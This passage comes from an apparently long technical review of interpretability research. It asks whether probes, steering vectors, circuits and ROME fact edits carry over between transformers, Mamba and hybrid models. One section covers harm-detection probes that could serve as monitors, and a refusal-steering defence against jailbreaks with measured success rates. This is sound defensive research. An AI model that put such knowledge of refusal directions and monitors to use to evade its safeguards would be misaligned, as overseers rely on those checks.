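Their other evidence is weaker than they suggest. They took two dictionaries of 16,384 sparse autoencoder features, one for each model, and fitted a linear map from the larger model's features to the smaller one's. The fit pairs features by their position in the dictionaries, but separately trained dictionaries have no common order. The remaining error, which they describe as low, is about 114. If each feature vector has length one, as is standard, the error with no map would be 128, so the map reduces the squared error by only about a fifth. Least squares would do about as well on unrelated features, because it has 3,584 coefficients to fit each column of 16,384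 values.

In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) carried directions between larger models, up to Llama 3.1 70B, and dropped the offset. Their directions track unsafe tool calls, where a model asks outside software to do something harmful. They fitted the maps only on harmless inputs, so the maps could not have directly learned the difference between safe and unsafe calls. They report that the carried directions still changed how often the larger models made unsafe calls.

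Bonás and colleagues still chose the layer and strength separately for each model, and the best layers were at different relative depths. For the Ministral pair, they took the direction from layer 21 of 34 in the smaller model and applied it at layer 20 of 40 in the larger one. Reusing a direction therefore saves some labelled examples, but researchers still need access to the target model's activations and a way to test the result.

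### Between model families

Bello and colleagues left open whether directions transfer between model families, partly because families split text into tokens differently. Sadeghi and Becker avoided this problem by comparing activations only at the end of each text. They fitted maps between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B on 12,800 neutral Wikipedia passages, without any labels for the concepts they planned to transfer.

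Their paper presents this as a comparison of three model families, but it is also partly a test across architectures, because Qwen3.5-9B is a hybrid. Eight of the twelve transfers were between a transformer and a hybrid.

They compared each carried direction with the one computed in the target model. For probes, they measured how much of the above-chance AUROC survived:

(AUROC_carried − 0.5) / (AUROC_own − 0.5)

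For steering, they divided the effect of the transferred vector by the effect of the target model's own vector, after setting their strengths so that both disturbed unrelated text equally. The table gives both shares as percentages.

| Transfer | Truthfulness probe | Truthfulness steering | Sentiment probe | Sentiment steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama to Qwen | 81 | 64 | 89 | 93 |
| Llama to Gemma | 89 | 44 | 86 | 72 |
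| Qwen to Llama | 83 | 54 | 91 | 65 |
| Qwen to Gemma | 88 | 53 | 91 | 70 |
| Gemma to Llama | 91 | 62 | 91 | 70 |
| Gemma to Qwen | 89 | 69 | 91 | 81 |

Probes transferred to another model kept 81 to 91 per cent of their performance, and steering kept a smaller share in 11 of the 12 cases. For a third concept, whether the model could answer a question, probes kept 89 to 96 per cent and steering kept 30 to 79 per cent.

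Directions transferred about as well to and from Qwen, the hybrid, as they did between the two transformers. On average across the table, probes kept 88 per cent in transfers involving Qwen and 89 per cent between Llama and Gemma, while steering kept 69 and 62 per cent. A comparison of one hybrid and two transformers can't rule out a small penalty for crossing architectures, but there is no sign of a large one.

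The gap between probes and steering is less certain than the count of 11 suggests. Before running the experiment, Sadeghi and Becker decided to call a share of at least 80 per cent strong and one below 50 per cent weak. By those criteria, nine of the twelve cases were inconclusive, mostly because the share for steering fell between the two thresholds. The twelve cases also come from only three models, so an oddity in one model affects eight of them.

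AUROC also overstates how well probes carry over, because a nearly perfect probe can lose much of its separation between classes with little effect on its score. When the researchers converted the scores to a measure of separation that doesn't level off near perfect performance, carried probes kept 65 to 79 per cent of their separation and beat steering in 9 cases instead of 11.

Some of the steering loss may come from the maps. They explained 48 to 70 per cent of the variance in the target model's activations on new neutral text, but only 13 to 47 per cent on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. Probes still did well. From Llama to Qwen, the probe kept 81 per cent of its performance even though the map explained only 16 per cent of the variance on the truthfulness texts.

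The choice between the two transport rules affected how well probes worked. When the researchers moved probes into Gemma with the rule for steering vectors, the probes kept at most 17 per cent of their performance, and one scored slightly below chance.

Sadeghi and Becker also replaced the affine map with a rotation fitted on the same neutral text. Probes kept 80 to 95 per cent of their performance in ten of the twelve cases. The two exceptions, both sentiment probes carried into Gemma, kept 57 and 76 per cent. This is the best evidence here that different models share directions for these concepts, because a rotation cannot stretch vectors and they fitted it without using either concept. They did not test steering vectors mapped with the rotation.

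A vector carried over from another model can also steer the target model without resembling the target's own vector. The sentiment vectors carried into Gemma had cosine similarities of −0.17 and −0.02 with the vector computed in Gemma, yet they produced 72 and 70 per cent of its effect. Most of Gemma's own vector apparently points along dimensions that have little to do with sentiment. Successful steering therefore does not prove that two models use the same direction.

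### When a rotation fits badly

In *Thinking in Different Spaces*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion about rotations. They mapped activations from five "teacher" models to four smaller "students". All the models are transformers, so "cross-architecture" in the paper's subtitle means across model families. They scored each map by R², the share of variance it explained. A score of zero means the map did no better than guessing the average activation every time, and a negative score means it did worse.

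| Map | R² on TruthfulQA | R² on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Affine | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Affine, fitted on shuffled pairs | −0.27 | −0.22 |
| Rotation only | −0.56 | −1.29 |

On both TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and GSM8K, which tests school arithmetic, the rotation did worse than a map fitted on mismatched pairs. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that an affine map can align the models' activation spaces but a rotation alone cannot.

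This is compatible with the success of rotated probes because the studies measured different things. R² measures the fit across every dimension of the activation, while a probe works if the rotation preserves one direction. The rotation tested here also had no offset, so any difference between the two models' average activations lowered R², whereas Sadeghi and Becker subtracted the averages before fitting theirs. A rotation can therefore transfer particular concepts even though it poorly describes how two models' activations relate as a whole.

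The maps also failed outside the subject they were fitted on. Maps from TruthfulQA had an average R² of −3.83 on GSM8K, and maps from GSM8K had −1.73 on TruthfulQA. Armstrong and colleagues take this as strong evidence that verbal and mathematical reasoning occupy separate parts of the activation space. A simpler explanation is that they fitted each map on only 200 questions of one kind, so it could capture only how those questions differ from each other. The maps that Sadeghi and Becker fitted on far more varied text lost accuracy on new material, but their R² stayed above zero.

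Finally, they used the maps to correct wrong answers. For questions that the teacher got right and the student got wrong, they blended the teacher's translated activation into the student's:

h = (1 − α) h_student + α (M h_teacher + b)

The method rescales the translated activation to the length of the student's own. The student then gave the right answer in 14 to 50 per cent of cases on TruthfulQA and 8.5 to 43 per cent on GSM8K, depending on the pair of models. Each figure is the best of 128 combinations of layers and strengths, so it overstates what a setting chosen in advance would achieve. The method also transfers a whole activation for each question rather than a fixed direction for a concept.

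A map's fit did not predict how many answers it corrected (the correlation was −0.07), so researchers have to test a transferred direction on the task itself.

### From transformers to recurrent models

Of these studies, Bosco and Srinivasan's used the target model least like a transformer. They trained a probe to tell harmful from harmless prompts in Llama 3.1 8B or Mistral 7B, then used a rotation to transfer it to Falcon-Mamba 7B, a pure state space model.

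The carried probe reached an AUROC of 1.00, the same as a probe trained in Falcon-Mamba. It did equally well on pairs of prompts matched for wording and length, where a classifier given only surface features scored 0.54. Good and excellent transfers are hard to tell apart when scores are this close to perfect, so the researchers also tested the probes on types of harm left out of both training and fitting. On the hardest type, discrimination, the carried probe scored 0.75 and Falcon-Mamba's own probe scored 0.78. Both averaged 0.95 across all eight types.

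As a control, they fitted the rotation on mismatched pairs, with Llama's activation from one prompt and Falcon-Mamba's from another. The carried probe's AUROC fell to 0.33, worse than guessing, so the rotation must be fitted on activations from the same prompts.

Bosco and Srinivasan conclude that the two architectures share one representation of harm. The evidence is good but weaker than they claim. They fitted the rotation on about 250 prompts, many of them harmful, and a rotation in 4,096 dimensions has more than eight million free parameters. The fit could have succeeded mainly by aligning one model's harmful prompts with the other's. Their control, which mismatched the pairs at random, doesn't rule this out because it would break that alignment too. A better test would shuffle the pairs only within the harmful group and within the harmless group.

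They also mistakenly argue that if the map had merely found Falcon-Mamba's own harm direction, the resulting probe would not do well and badly on the same types of harm as Falcon-Mamba's own probe. It would, because the two probes would be nearly the same.

The map was also not a pure rotation of the original activations, because the researchers first rescaled every dimension in each model to the same variance. Without this step, the fit failed to line up the right directions. Rescaling stretches the activations, which a Procrustes map is supposed to rule out. Fitting a rotation from a transformer to Falcon-Mamba on neutral text, as Sadeghi and Becker did for the hybrid, would be a better test.

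Llama's probe also reached 1.00 in the recurrent model RWKV-6 and in the hybrid Zamba2, compared with 0.43 and 0.52 for rotations fitted on mismatched pairs. The transferred direction also had a causal effect on refusal. The evidence for this was clear in Falcon-Mamba and at Zamba2's Mamba layers, less clear in RWKV-6, and inconclusive at Zamba2's attention layers. RWKV-6 and Zamba2 each had only one suitable safety-trained version, so the researchers could not check whether the weaker results were specific to those models.

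### Detecting harm with few labels

A probe carried over from another model is most useful when labelled examples from the new model are scarce. Bosco and Srinivasan compared two methods using the same small set of labelled prompts in Falcon-Mamba. One used the prompts to fit a ridge map from Llama, then carried over a direction based on Llama's plentiful labels. The other computed a difference of averages in Falcon-Mamba from those prompts alone. Both were tested on prompts from a type of harm absent from their training data.

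The carried direction outperformed the local direction at every number of labelled prompts. Its AUROC was 0.78 against 0.75 with 4 prompts, and 0.92 against 0.87 with 64. The difference could matter more in a monitoring system than these figures suggest. With 64 labels and a threshold that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of harmless prompts, the carried direction caught 74.2 per cent of harmful prompts and the local direction caught 62.8 per cent. When the test prompts came from familiar types of harm, both methods scored 1.00 with only four labels, so carrying the direction gave no advantage.

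The gain doesn't require the two models to share much structure. With k prompts as the columns of X_A and X_B, and leaving out the offset, the ridge map turns a direction v into

M v = X_B (X_Aᵀ X_A + αI)⁻¹ X_Aᵀ v

The last part, X_Aᵀ v, contains the k prompts' scores along Llama's direction. The result is a weighted sum of Falcon-Mamba's activations on those prompts, with weights that depend on the scores. The scores serve as graded labels of how harmful each prompt is, and they carry more information than yes-or-no labels. That would make the method useful even between models that represent harm quite differently.

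### Where to estimate the direction

A researcher can compute a direction from the residual stream or from one layer's output before it joins the stream. Bosco and Srinivasan call the second place the write site. They used the output of attention in a transformer, the output of the whole block in Falcon-Mamba, and the output of the time-mix module in RWKV-6. Zamba2 has two write sites because both its Mamba layers and its attention layers add to the stream.

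They tested the choice with a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. When a detector flagged a prompt, they added the refusal direction to make the model more likely to decline. Without the defence, one kind of jailbreak succeeded 98 per cent of the time on both Falcon-Mamba and Mistral. The table shows the success rate with the defence. For each model, the added vector was the same size in all three rows.

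| Direction estimated at | Push applied at | Falcon-Mamba | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write site | Write site | 6% | 15% |
| Write site | Residual stream | 6% | 23% |
| Residual stream | Residual stream | 100% | 48% |

The results depended heavily on where the researchers estimated the direction. Changing where they applied the push made little difference, as one would expect if layers simply add to the stream. The push reduced Falcon-Mamba's output to repetitive text, which the automated judge counted as a successful attack, so the 100 per cent figure does not mean that the model gave harmful answers.

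The stream holds the sum of everything earlier layers wrote, and its activations were about 8 times as long as the block outputs in Falcon-Mamba and 28 times as long as the attention outputs in Mistral. A difference of averages computed there probably includes much that is unrelated to refusal. This doesn't prevent steering in general, since Paulo and colleagues computed working vectors from the streams of Mamba and RWKV, and Sadeghi and Becker did the same in two transformers and a hybrid. The stream's direction also worked in Falcon-Mamba over a narrow range of weaker steering strengths. The write site may mainly give researchers more room for error when they set the strength.

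A probe can detect harm accurately at a place in the model that has little effect on refusal. Inside Falcon-Mamba's recurrent layers, a probe on Δ, which sets how far new input overwrites the state, detected harm with an AUROC of 0.95, close to the 0.99 at the block output. Yet when the researchers held Δ constant, the model refused about as often as before. In Zamba2's Mamba layers, the direction controlled refusal well, but the detector flagged every harmless prompt inside a jailbreak template, even after the researchers added such prompts to its training data.

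A researcher using a refusal direction in an unfamiliar model cannot treat the model as just a stack of residual vectors, because finding the write site requires knowing how the architecture is built. Mechanism-level methods also need this kind of knowledge, but getting enough of it to find the write site takes little work. The researcher only has to find where each layer's output joins the residual stream and test which layers give a clean direction.

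## What becomes of attention-head circuits when there are no attention heads?

Mamba has no attention heads, so researchers looking in it for two well-known transformer circuits had to search among different components. For the simpler circuit, they found components that carry out roughly the same steps. For the other, they found the layer that performs much of the computation but could not explain the whole process.

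### Induction in a transformer

After the sequence A B … A, the two attention heads of the induction circuit make the model more likely to predict B next. If "Marie Curie" appears in a text and "Marie" appears again later, the circuit raises the score of "Curie".

When token B follows token A, a previous-token head at B's position attends to A and writes into the residual stream that B followed an A. When A appears again, an induction head at its new position produces a query that matches positions following an A. B's key matches this query because of what the previous-token head wrote, so the induction head attends to B and copies it into the prediction. The previous-token head has to be in an earlier layer, because all the heads in one layer read the stream before any of them writes to it.

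### Induction in Mamba

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) looked for this circuit in a 24-layer Mamba with 130 million parameters. They used path patching, a form of activation patching in which the replaced activation can affect the output only along chosen routes. They took the replacement activations from sequences with a different B or a different first A, then measured the change in B's logit, the model's raw score for that token before the softmax.

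They worked backwards from the answer, first replacing each layer's recurrent state just before the second A. Layer 17 had by far the largest effect. Within that layer, they replaced the inputs to the state, and then the inputs to the short convolution that feeds the state. The table shows the average change in B's logit, as a range over gaps of 8 to 128 tokens between the two As.

| Activation replaced in layer 17 | Change in B's logit |
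|---|---|
| State just before the second A | −8.1 to −10.2 |
| Input to the state at the first A or at B | 0 to −0.01 |
| Input to the state one token after B | −9.1 to −16.8 |
| Input to the convolution at B, from a sequence with a different B | −9.1 to −15.2 |
| Input to the convolution at A, from a sequence with a different first A | −8.3 to −11.4 |

The convolution blends each token with the three before it. In "Marie Curie won", for example, it merges "Marie" and "Curie" at "won", one token after the name ends, and layer 17 writes the pair into its state. When "Marie" appears again, the model uses that state to predict "Curie".

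These experiments show that the state carries B and that B's score depends on which token came before it. They do not show how the last step works, in which the model reaches the second A and selects B from everything else in the state. The results are also less clear over long gaps. At 64 and 128 tokens, replacing layer 12's state lowered B's logit by about 2 points, more than replacing the state of layer 20, the only other layer the paper singles out.

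| Step | Transformer | Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| Link B to the A before it | Previous-token head, at B | Convolution in layer 17, one token after B |
| Keep the pair | Key and value stored for B | Fixed-size state of layer 17 |
| Find B when A returns | Induction head in a later layer | Reading from the state of layer 17 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the two architectures implement the same algorithm, though they acknowledge that they did not measure how similar the circuits are. The steps match, but any model that solves this task has to connect A with B, remember the connection and look it up, so some of the similarity comes from the task.

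The details a researcher needs to intervene did not carry over. The transformer's circuit spans two layers, while a single Mamba block can do most of the computation because its convolution comes before its state. The position to intervene at also changes, so a researcher who followed the transformer's diagram and changed the input to Mamba's state at B would see almost no effect.

The delay is odd because the convolution already covers both A and B when it reaches B, so the layer could store the pair then. Wang and colleagues do not know why this happens later. The delay is probably not specific to one model or task, since they also saw it when Mamba had to keep track of people's names, and another pair of researchers found it in a larger Mamba.

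### Keeping track of names

That second task is indirect object identification. Given "After Tom and Anna sat down, Tom handed a book to", the model should answer "Anna", the name that appears only once. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small, an early transformer, gets about 80 per cent of such prompts right. The model's circuit for this task has name-mover heads, which attend from the last word to the earlier names and copy the right one, and S-inhibition heads, which suppress the repeated name. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) also describes negative name-mover heads, which lower the score of the right answer.

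Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, studied a 48-layer Mamba with 370 million parameters that solves about 96 per cent of their prompts. They mostly used a harder version of the task with three names, two of which appear again, because they found the two-name version too simple and its results misleading.

Several experiments suggested that layer 39 was important. In one, the researchers stopped every layer from moving task-relevant information between tokens, then restored the most helpful layer at each step until accuracy reached about 90 per cent. Layer 39 was always the first they restored, and layer 15 was also in every final set. As in the smaller Mamba, layer 39's convolution shifted each name one token forward. The layer then moved the information needed for the answer to the last token, which is roughly what name-mover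 heads do in GPT-2.

The researchers could also change the answer by editing layer 39. For each name and position, they averaged the input to the layer's state one token after the name. They then subtracted one name's average and added another's. This made the new name score higher than the original more than 95 per cent of the time. Steering vectors are usually computed as a difference of averages too, and here that method worked inside the circuit once the researchers knew which layer and token to use.

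In the swaps, averages from the first three name positions were largely interchangeable, but they worked poorly when swapped into the fourth and fifth, where names appear for the second time. Layer 39's convolution reaches back only two tokens in practice, too few to tell whether a name is a repeat, so an earlier layer must mark the repeats. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso did not establish how it does this, or how later layers turn layer 39's output into a prediction.

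Automatic tools for finding circuits worked on Mamba with modest changes, for the same reason that steering does. Because layers add their outputs to the residual stream, a researcher can replace layer i's contribution to layer j's input without touching anything else:

input(j) − output(i) + output′(i)

Here output′(i) comes from a prompt with a different name. Running the model once for every pair of layers is slow, so edge attribution patching estimates each effect from a gradient:

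score(i→j) ≈ (output′(i) − output(i)) · ∇(j)

where ∇(j) is the gradient of the performance measure with respect to layer j's input. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso kept the fewest connections that gave at least 85 per cent accuracy, then pruned them with a slower method that tests each connection directly. The result scored 88 per cent on new prompts.

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso call the resulting graphs sparse, but in a version that tracks token positions, at least one name has a direct connection from the input embeddings to every layer up to 40 except layer 33. The tools also do not explain what each part does. They describe their results as initial evidence that circuit methods work well on Mamba, which is fair for the search procedure. But the graph does not yet identify Mamba's equivalent of an S-inhibition head, so it is too early to say whether Mamba and GPT-2 solve the task in the same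 way.

### Cutting the link between two tokens

Attention knockout traces how information travels through a transformer. To stop token q from attending to token k, a researcher sets the attention score between them to minus infinity before the softmax, which gives k a weight of zero. If the model then fails to recall a fact, the recall probably depended on that link.

Mamba has no attention scores, but its recurrence implies something similar. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2025), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, start from the state update, s(t) = A(t) s(t−1) + B(t) x(t), and the step that reads from the state:

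y(t) = C(t) s(t)

Here y(t) is what the state passes on at token t, and C(t) sets how to read it. Starting from an empty state and substituting repeatedly gives

y(i) = Σ α(i,j) x(j), α(i,j) = C(i) A(i)···A(j+1) B(j)

where the sum covers every token j up to i. The number α(i,j) plays the part of an attention weight. If A is always 0.5 and B and C are always 1, the third token's output is x(3) + 0.5x(2) + 0.25x(1).

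Mamba's implicit attention weights do not pass through a softmax as a transformer's do, so they need not sum to one. The weight that token i gives to an earlier token j also depends on the tokens between them, because each one controls how much of the state survives. Mamba also has far more sets of these weights, because every channel of a layer has its own. Ali and colleagues give the example of a small vision Mamba with 384 channels per layer, where a comparable transformer has 3 heads.

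Sen Sharma and colleagues, working from a 2024 preprint of that paper, tried to cut single links between tokens by subtracting the term for token k from the output at token q. Mamba could often still refer to k, because the convolution blends four neighbouring tokens into each x. This means x(k+1), x(k+2) and x(k+3) also carry information about k. Removing that information would require separating out k's share of each blend, which is hard to do accurately because a nonlinear function follows the convolution.

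In the induction circuit, B enters the state one token late. This makes the leak worse, because cutting the link to B's own position would remove almost nothing.

Sen Sharma and colleagues used a coarser intervention. Across a window of ten layers, they replaced the input to the convolution at token k with an average over 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. This hides k from all later tokens instead of just one. They tested it on 700 facts that pair a subject with an attribute, such as an athlete and a sport. Hiding the subject lowered the probability of the right answer most in the early layers, where the model is probably still combining the tokens of a multi-token name, and again around layers 43 to 48. Hiding the other words, which specify the relation, lowered the probability by up to half in the early-middle layers.

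Hiding a token shows when Mamba must pass on its information, but not where that information goes. If hiding the subject ruins the answer, the subject's information may have gone directly to the last token or through a word in between. Sen Sharma and colleagues therefore could not make strong claims about the last token, where researchers have found that transformers extract the answer.

Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, went back to cutting single links. They set α(i,j) to zero across nine layers at a time and argued that this simple version works well enough, since it reproduces patterns known from transformers. They tested it on 672 facts that all the models in their main comparison answered correctly. In GPT-2, Mamba-1 and Mamba-2, cutting the links from the subject to the last token in the later-middle layers clearly lowered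 the probability of the right answer. This agrees with the second drop that Sen Sharma and colleagues found.

GPT-2 depended on links to the relation words in its earliest layers, while the Mamba models depended on them only in later layers. The leak could explain some of this difference. In "Beats Music is owned by", information about "Music" may enter the state at "is", which the researchers count as a relation word. If so, cutting the links to relation words would also remove some information about the subject.

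In Mamba-1, cutting the last token's link to itself in the final nine layers raised the probability of the right answer to nearly 1, however likely the answer had been before. Endy and colleagues don't explain this result. The model already got all the test facts right, so the cut may simply raise the probability of whatever Mamba was already going to output. If so, a change in probability after a knockout does not always measure how much information the link carried.

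The recurrence also allows a kind of knockout with no equivalent in a transformer. Some channels of Mamba's state decay quickly and others slowly, depending on the parameter A. Endy and colleagues found that blocking information flow from the subject to the last token in the slowest third of channels had an effect similar to blocking it in all of them, while blocking it in the fastest third had almost no effect.

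*LaTIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) proposes another way to break Mamba's computation down by token, because it finds that earlier methods struggle to capture precise interactions between tokens.

### Retrieval heads in Mamba and hybrid models

Researchers can also use hidden attention to look for heads in models built without them. Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, treat each of Mamba's token-mixing matrices as a head and ask which ones retrieve information from the prompt.

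The researchers began with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. To answer with a letter, a model has to find the option it believes is correct and retrieve that option's label. In the transformer Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers traced this process to two attention heads. A gather head summarizes each option at the line break that ends it. In the next layer, an aggregate head at the end of the prompt attends to those line breaks and picks out the right summary.

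Bick and colleagues removed Llama's last layers, stopping just before MMLU accuracy collapsed, and then switched off all but two heads in the last two remaining layers. The model still scored 66 per cent on MMLU. Switching off either head as well lowered the score to about 25 per cent, the level expected from guessing. Scores on tests of general knowledge barely changed, so the two heads retrieve the answer label and the knowledge lies elsewhere in the model.

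The same approach found gather and aggregate heads in Falcon-Mamba 7B and in Llamba-8B, a Mamba-2 model. As a check, the researchers restricted the gather heads to tokens within one option and the aggregate heads to the line breaks, and they report no loss of accuracy. But Mamba's heads are less precise and spread their weight over neighbouring tokens, so a model needs more of them. The shortened Llama kept 98 per cent of its MMLU score with one aggregate head, while Llamba needed two to keep 95 per cent and Falcon-Mamba needed four to keep 86 per cent.

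Llamba is weak evidence that different architectures arrive at the same mechanism, because its developers trained it to imitate Llama, and its retrieval heads are in the same two layers as Llama's. Falcon-Mamba is a better test because it was not trained to imitate a transformer. Bick and colleagues also discuss an opposing result by Arora and colleagues, who found that transformers retrieve through stored key-value associations, while state space models retrieve directly. Those experiments used models of at most three layers on artificial tasks, which may explain the disagreement. "Gather and aggregate" may also be broad enough to describe more than one algorithm.

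In hybrid models, aggregation seems to move to the attention layers. Bick and colleagues stopped nine attention heads in Zamba2-7B from gathering information at the last token and left its Mamba layers alone. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 64.3 to 34.9 per cent, while general knowledge stayed at about 70 per cent. This shows that the model needs those heads, but its Mamba layers may still contribute to retrieval. Zeng and colleagues found that in another hybrid, Qwen3.5-9B, recurrent layers build the query that an attention layer then uses.

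A transformer's attention head can work inside a Mamba model trained to imitate that transformer. Bick and colleagues trained each layer of a Mamba-2 model separately to reproduce the output of the matching layer in Llama. The assembled model came close to Llama on general knowledge (64 against 69 per cent) but scored only 33 per cent on MMLU, against Llama's 67. Putting Llama's original layer 17 back raised the MMLU score to 50 per cent with no further training, while putting back most other layers made little difference or lowered it. Restoring only one head from layer 17 gave 44 per cent, and a second head accounted for the rest of the gain.

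This is result transfer of a component from a transformer to a recurrent model. It works because the recurrent layers learned to imitate Llama's activations, so the head receives roughly the inputs it received in Llama. The head would be useless in Falcon-Mamba, whose residual stream has unrelated coordinates.

Bick, Xing and Gu used this to build hybrids in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026). They switched off each head of a transformer in turn and measured how much accuracy it lost on an artificial task that required looking up a value in a list of pairs. They kept the heads whose removal lowered accuracy most, replaced the others with recurrent ones, and trained the resulting hybrid to imitate the original. The table shows the hybrid's average score on five retrieval-heavy tests, as a percentage of the original's.

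| Attention heads kept | From Llama-3.2-1B | From Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49 | 52 |
| 5 | 88 | 90 |
| 10 | 95 | 96 |
| 20 | 96 | 97 |
| All (512 or 336) | 98 | 99 |

Ten heads recovered most of the lost performance, whereas earlier hybrids of this kind kept at least a quarter of all heads. The average somewhat overstates the gain, because one of the five tests is the artificial task used to choose the heads. Without that task, the Llama hybrid's share rises from 66 to 93 per cent instead of from 49 to 95. Most of that gain comes from SWDE, a test of extracting information from web pages. MMLU rose only from 39 to 42 per cent, compared with 46 for the original, so these heads explain little of MMLU performance in this small model.

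The researchers could also shrink the recurrent state to an eighth of its size with limited loss once the attention heads were in place. This suggests that a pure state space model uses much of its state to make up for weak retrieval. A circuit found in such a model may therefore look quite different in a hybrid, even if both use the same kind of recurrent layer.

### From one transformer to another

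Circuits also need to carry over between models with the same architecture. Head numbers do not correspond between models, so Trott asks in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* in what broader sense two circuits might do the same thing. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) warn in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* that researchers rarely check whether a circuit reappears when they train the same architecture again. Some published circuits may therefore be specific to a single training run.

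The roles of heads seem to carry over better than their locations. The gather and aggregate heads in Llama 3.1 8B resemble the "content gatherer" and "correct letter" heads that earlier researchers had found in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter transformer from another company. Someone moving from Chinchilla to Llama would still have had to find the heads again, but would have known to look for attention heads with those two patterns. Mamba has no attention heads, so they would first have had to work out what counts as a head.

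Endy and colleagues found some evidence that changing the architecture adds differences beyond those between models that share one. In their knockout tests, the last token depended on similar words at similar depths in GPT-2, Llama 3 and Mistral, and all three differed from the Mamba models. But these tests group tokens into a few broad categories and block many layers at once, so the three transformers could produce similar results while using quite different heads.

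## Does editing facts at a chosen layer work in a model built differently?

The fact-editing method ROME is the main exception to the pattern that component edits carry over less readily to new architectures. It was designed to edit an MLP, but it also worked on three different matrices in Mamba, which has no MLPs. One likely reason is that ROME depends less on the exact location of the edit than its design suggests.

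### Where a transformer recalls a fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed ROME after using causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to look for where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. They gave the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", added random noise to the subject's token vectors, and then restored one activation at a time to its original value.

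Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual vector at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers look up facts about a subject once the model has processed the subject's full name, and that attention later copies the result to the last token of the prompt.

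### How ROME changes a fact

ROME treats the second matrix of an MLP, W₂, as a memory. Its input, k = σ(W₁h + b₁), is a key, and its output, W₂k, is the value stored under that key.

To make a model call Emmanuel Macron the President of England, a researcher first runs the model on about 50 short random texts that end in his name and averages the keys at the name's last token. The average is the subject's key, k*.

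The researcher then uses gradient descent to find the new value, v*, a vector that, when it replaces the MLP's output at that token, makes the model answer "England". The objective also penalizes changes to how the model continues "Emmanuel Macron is a", so that the edit affects the model's other outputs about him as little as possible.

Finally, the researcher changes the matrix so that it maps k* to v*:

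W₂′ = W₂ + (v* − W₂k*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

C measures how strongly keys from ordinary Wikipedia text use each direction. The added term is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one. Multiplying W₂′ by k* gives exactly v*.

As an example, let W₂ be the 2×2 identity matrix, k* = (1, 1), v* = (1, 3) and C = diag(3, 1). The old value is (1, 1), so the edit must add (0, 2). With semicolons between rows, the update is [0 0; 0.5 1.5] and the new matrix is [1 0; 0.5 2.5], which maps (1, 1) to (1, 3). The edit also changes the value for another key, (1, 0), from (1, 0) to (1, 0.5). If C were the identity matrix, that value would become (1, 1), so using C = diag(3, 1) halves the side effect on the (1, 0) direction, which ordinary text uses often.

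For any key k, the output changes by

α(k)(v* − W₂k*), where α(k) = k*ᵀC⁻¹k / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The factor α is 1 for the edited subject and should be close to 0 for unrelated ones. ROME therefore acts much like a steering vector that is applied only when the model processes the edited subject.

Meng and colleagues tested it on CounterFact, a dataset of false facts to insert, with three measures:

- Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one.
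- Generalization is the same share for rewordings of the prompt.
- Specificity is the share of prompts about similar subjects on which the model still prefers the true answer. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the Louvre should stay in Paris.

On GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 100 per cent for efficacy, 96.4 for generalization and 75.4 for specificity, compared with a specificity of 78.1 for the unedited model. Specificity is the hardest of the three to achieve. On GPT-J, a larger transformer, ordinary fine-tuning also reached 100 per cent efficacy, but its specificity was 10.3 per cent, compared with 78.9 for ROME. Efficacy and generalization are lenient measures because the new answer only has to be more probable than the old one, not more probable than every other word.

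### Editing Mamba

Sen Sharma and colleagues repeated the tracing and the editing on Mamba-2.8b and on Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of similar size. In the tracing, they swapped one subject for another instead of adding noise. Across 400 facts, Mamba's residual vector mattered most at the subject's last token in the early-to-middle layers and at the prompt's last token in the later layers, the same two places already known from transformers.

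Mamba resembled the transformer less closely inside the layers. In the transformer, MLP outputs matter at the subject but not at the end of the prompt. Mamba's block computes W(s ⊙ g), where s is the recurrent output and g is a gate. Like attention, s mattered only at the end of the prompt. No part of the block mattered only at the subject. The gate came closest, but its effects were very weak.

The output of the whole block had strong effects in both places. Sen Sharma and colleagues subtracted the separate effects of s and g from the block's effect, found that a large effect remained at the subject, and attributed it to the matrix W. That inference is doubtful because the block multiplies s by g, so restoring both together can have a larger effect than the sum of the effects of restoring each alone, even if W plays no special part.

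Tracing therefore left three candidates for editing: W, the matrix U at the start of the recurrent path, and the matrix V at the start of the gate. V was a natural choice by analogy with a transformer, because the gate's effects were concentrated at the subject and its output, like an MLP's, does not pass through the part of the layer that moves information between tokens.

Sen Sharma and colleagues tried editing all three matrices across the layers, using 2,000 CounterFact edits. Each matrix gave high overall scores over a range of early-to-middle layers. Edits to U generalized poorly in the early layers. Edits to V lost efficacy and generalization abruptly at some middle layers, so a researcher who followed the analogy would have chosen an unreliable matrix. Edits to W worked best overall, until their scores fell after about layer 43. The researchers describe W's results as similar to those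 for the MLP matrix in Pythia.

So the procedure and the token carried over, but the researchers had to search again for the matrix to edit. The search probably didn't succeed by luck, because edits worked at many neighbouring layers.

Sen Sharma and colleagues also compared how the models get from a subject to an answer. For each relation, such as a country's capital, they replaced that part of the computation with one linear formula:

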